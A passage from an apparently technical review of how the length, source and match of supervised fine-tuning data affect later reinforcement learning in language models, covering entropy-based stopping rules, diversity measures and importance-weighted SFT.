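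A test of label smoothing raises further doubts about this mechanism. Label smoothing gives every token in the vocabulary a small share of the probability in the SFT target. At 5.8 passes, it raised pass@1 before RL to 0.600. At that rate, fewer than 2% of groups would tie if the training problems were equally easy. Yet pass@10 never exceeded 0.214 in evaluations during RL, so something other than a shortage of mixed groups must have damaged this model first. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 lowered the peak from 0.824 to 0.684 after one pass of SFT and from 0.527 to 0.461 after 5.8 passes. Both tests used only one seed.

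Longer SFT did little harm to a larger base model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Its pass@1 was between 0.351 and 0.413 before RL, and its final pass@10 was between 0.841 and 0.884 for all four amounts of SFT. The two models differ in family and ability as well as size, so this doesn't establish that high initial accuracy protected the larger one. Neither model had a run without SFT, so the study only compares different amounts of it.

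### Competing stopping rules

Aphale and Liu propose two checks on entropy. The first rejects a checkpoint before RL if its entropy is below 0.18. The second stops an RL run if entropy falls by more than half between steps 10 and 150, which would save 62.5% of the planned steps. The checks identify the worst checkpoint but not the best one. Aphale and Liu write in their conference slides that the checks select the checkpoint with 1.9 passes, but its entropy was 0.163, so the first check would reject it. In the seed that they used to set the cutoffs, neither check would reject the checkpoint with 3.8 passes, although it had the second-lowest peak.

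Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT*, also recommend using diversity to decide when to stop SFT. In their experiments on mathematics, the SFT checkpoint with the best score often wasn't the best starting point for RL. The model had drifted too far from the base model even before it showed ordinary overfitting. Starting from the checkpoint with the most diverse outputs worked better. They measured diversity by entropy or by self-BLEU, which counts how much wording a model's samples share. They also changed the SFT loss to limit further training on individual tokens and longer passages, which improved the results after RL even more.

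Another rule uses performance on unseen examples. Kang et al. (2026), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. Higher scores after SFT did not reliably lead to higher scores after RL. In some cases, SFT followed by RL scored far below RL applied directly to the base model. Better predictors of the final result were the model's loss on held-out reasoning examples and the share of problems it solved at least once in many attempts. But the second measure would hardly have distinguished Aphale and Liu's Qwen checkpoints, which all scored between 90% and 93% with 64 attempts.

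The number of passes through the data is also a poor measure of how much SFT is too much. Kang et al. usually got better results from two passes through half of their examples than from one pass through all of them. Both involve the same amount of training, so this suggests that a little repetition can help.

The best length of SFT also depends on the next training stage. In *From SFT to RL*, Li, Yu and Wang (2026) trained models to find security flaws in C and C++ code. More SFT consistently improved the results of later preference optimization, which uses a fixed set of answers, but too much SFT limited the gains from GRPO. They conclude that too much SFT keeps the model from sampling the alternatives that GRPO needs.

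### Source and match

The length of supervised training can't fully account for the harm, so the training examples must matter too. Olmo regained variety during a second round of SFT on 2.2 million examples, while Llama lost answer formats in the self-modelling study even though its best SFT checkpoint came after only one or two passes over the data.

Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who want varied outputs to draw SFT examples from several models instead of one or two. Their comparison of Think and Instruct data supports this advice but doesn't isolate the effect of using more models, because the two datasets also differed in purpose and format. Kang et al. found that training only on short examples could raise the score after SFT, but often led to worse results after RL than training on examples of varying lengths. In *SED-SFT*, Chen, Liu and Meng argue that the usual SFT loss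 itself often narrows a model's responses, which leaves RL less to explore.

How a teacher model produces its reasoning also affects the results of SFT. In the security study, the researchers compared two methods. In the first, they gave the teacher the code without the answer, sampled several explanations and kept those that correctly identified the flaw or its absence. In the second, they showed the teacher a description of the flaw and the code that fixed it, then asked for an explanation. The second method yields usable examples for more of the difficult cases, but the teacher may invent a justification for a conclusion it already knows. SFT worked better with the explanations written without the answer, which Li and colleagues attribute to false details in the other set.

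Even good examples can be a poor match for the model that learns from them. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that stronger SFT checkpoints can finish well below weaker ones after identical RL. It blames the gap between the model that wrote the SFT examples and the model that RL will train on its own samples. The paper's method, PEAR, uses importance sampling to correct for this gap. In its basic form, importance sampling weights an example by the ratio

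$$w=\frac{\text{probability under the model being trained}}{\text{probability under the model that wrote it}}.$$

PEAR weights SFT data by the smaller model's probability of writing it divided by the teacher's. If the teacher writes a passage with probability 0.5 and the smaller model would write it with probability 0.01, the weight is 0.02. If both would write it equally often, the weight is 1. SFT then concentrates on material that the smaller model could plausibly produce during RL. The weights can apply to tokens, blocks of text or whole responses. PEAR improved pass@8 after RL by up to 30 points on the AIME 2025 competition. This explanation fits the search agents that trained more stably on examples from a small model than on examples from a 72B model.

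SFT can do harm even when it uses a model's own words. Zeng and colleagues' SFT examples included answers that the starting model had written, but the fixed layout around them still damaged its ability to use other formats. Whether SFT helps also depends on what the model lacks. Eight examples of a layout helped OLMo-2-1B because its answers were often unreadable to the scorer. Qwen2.5-VL could learn the required layout from a prompt and a format reward, so SFT had little to add, and the reasoning examples lowered its accuracy by up to six points.
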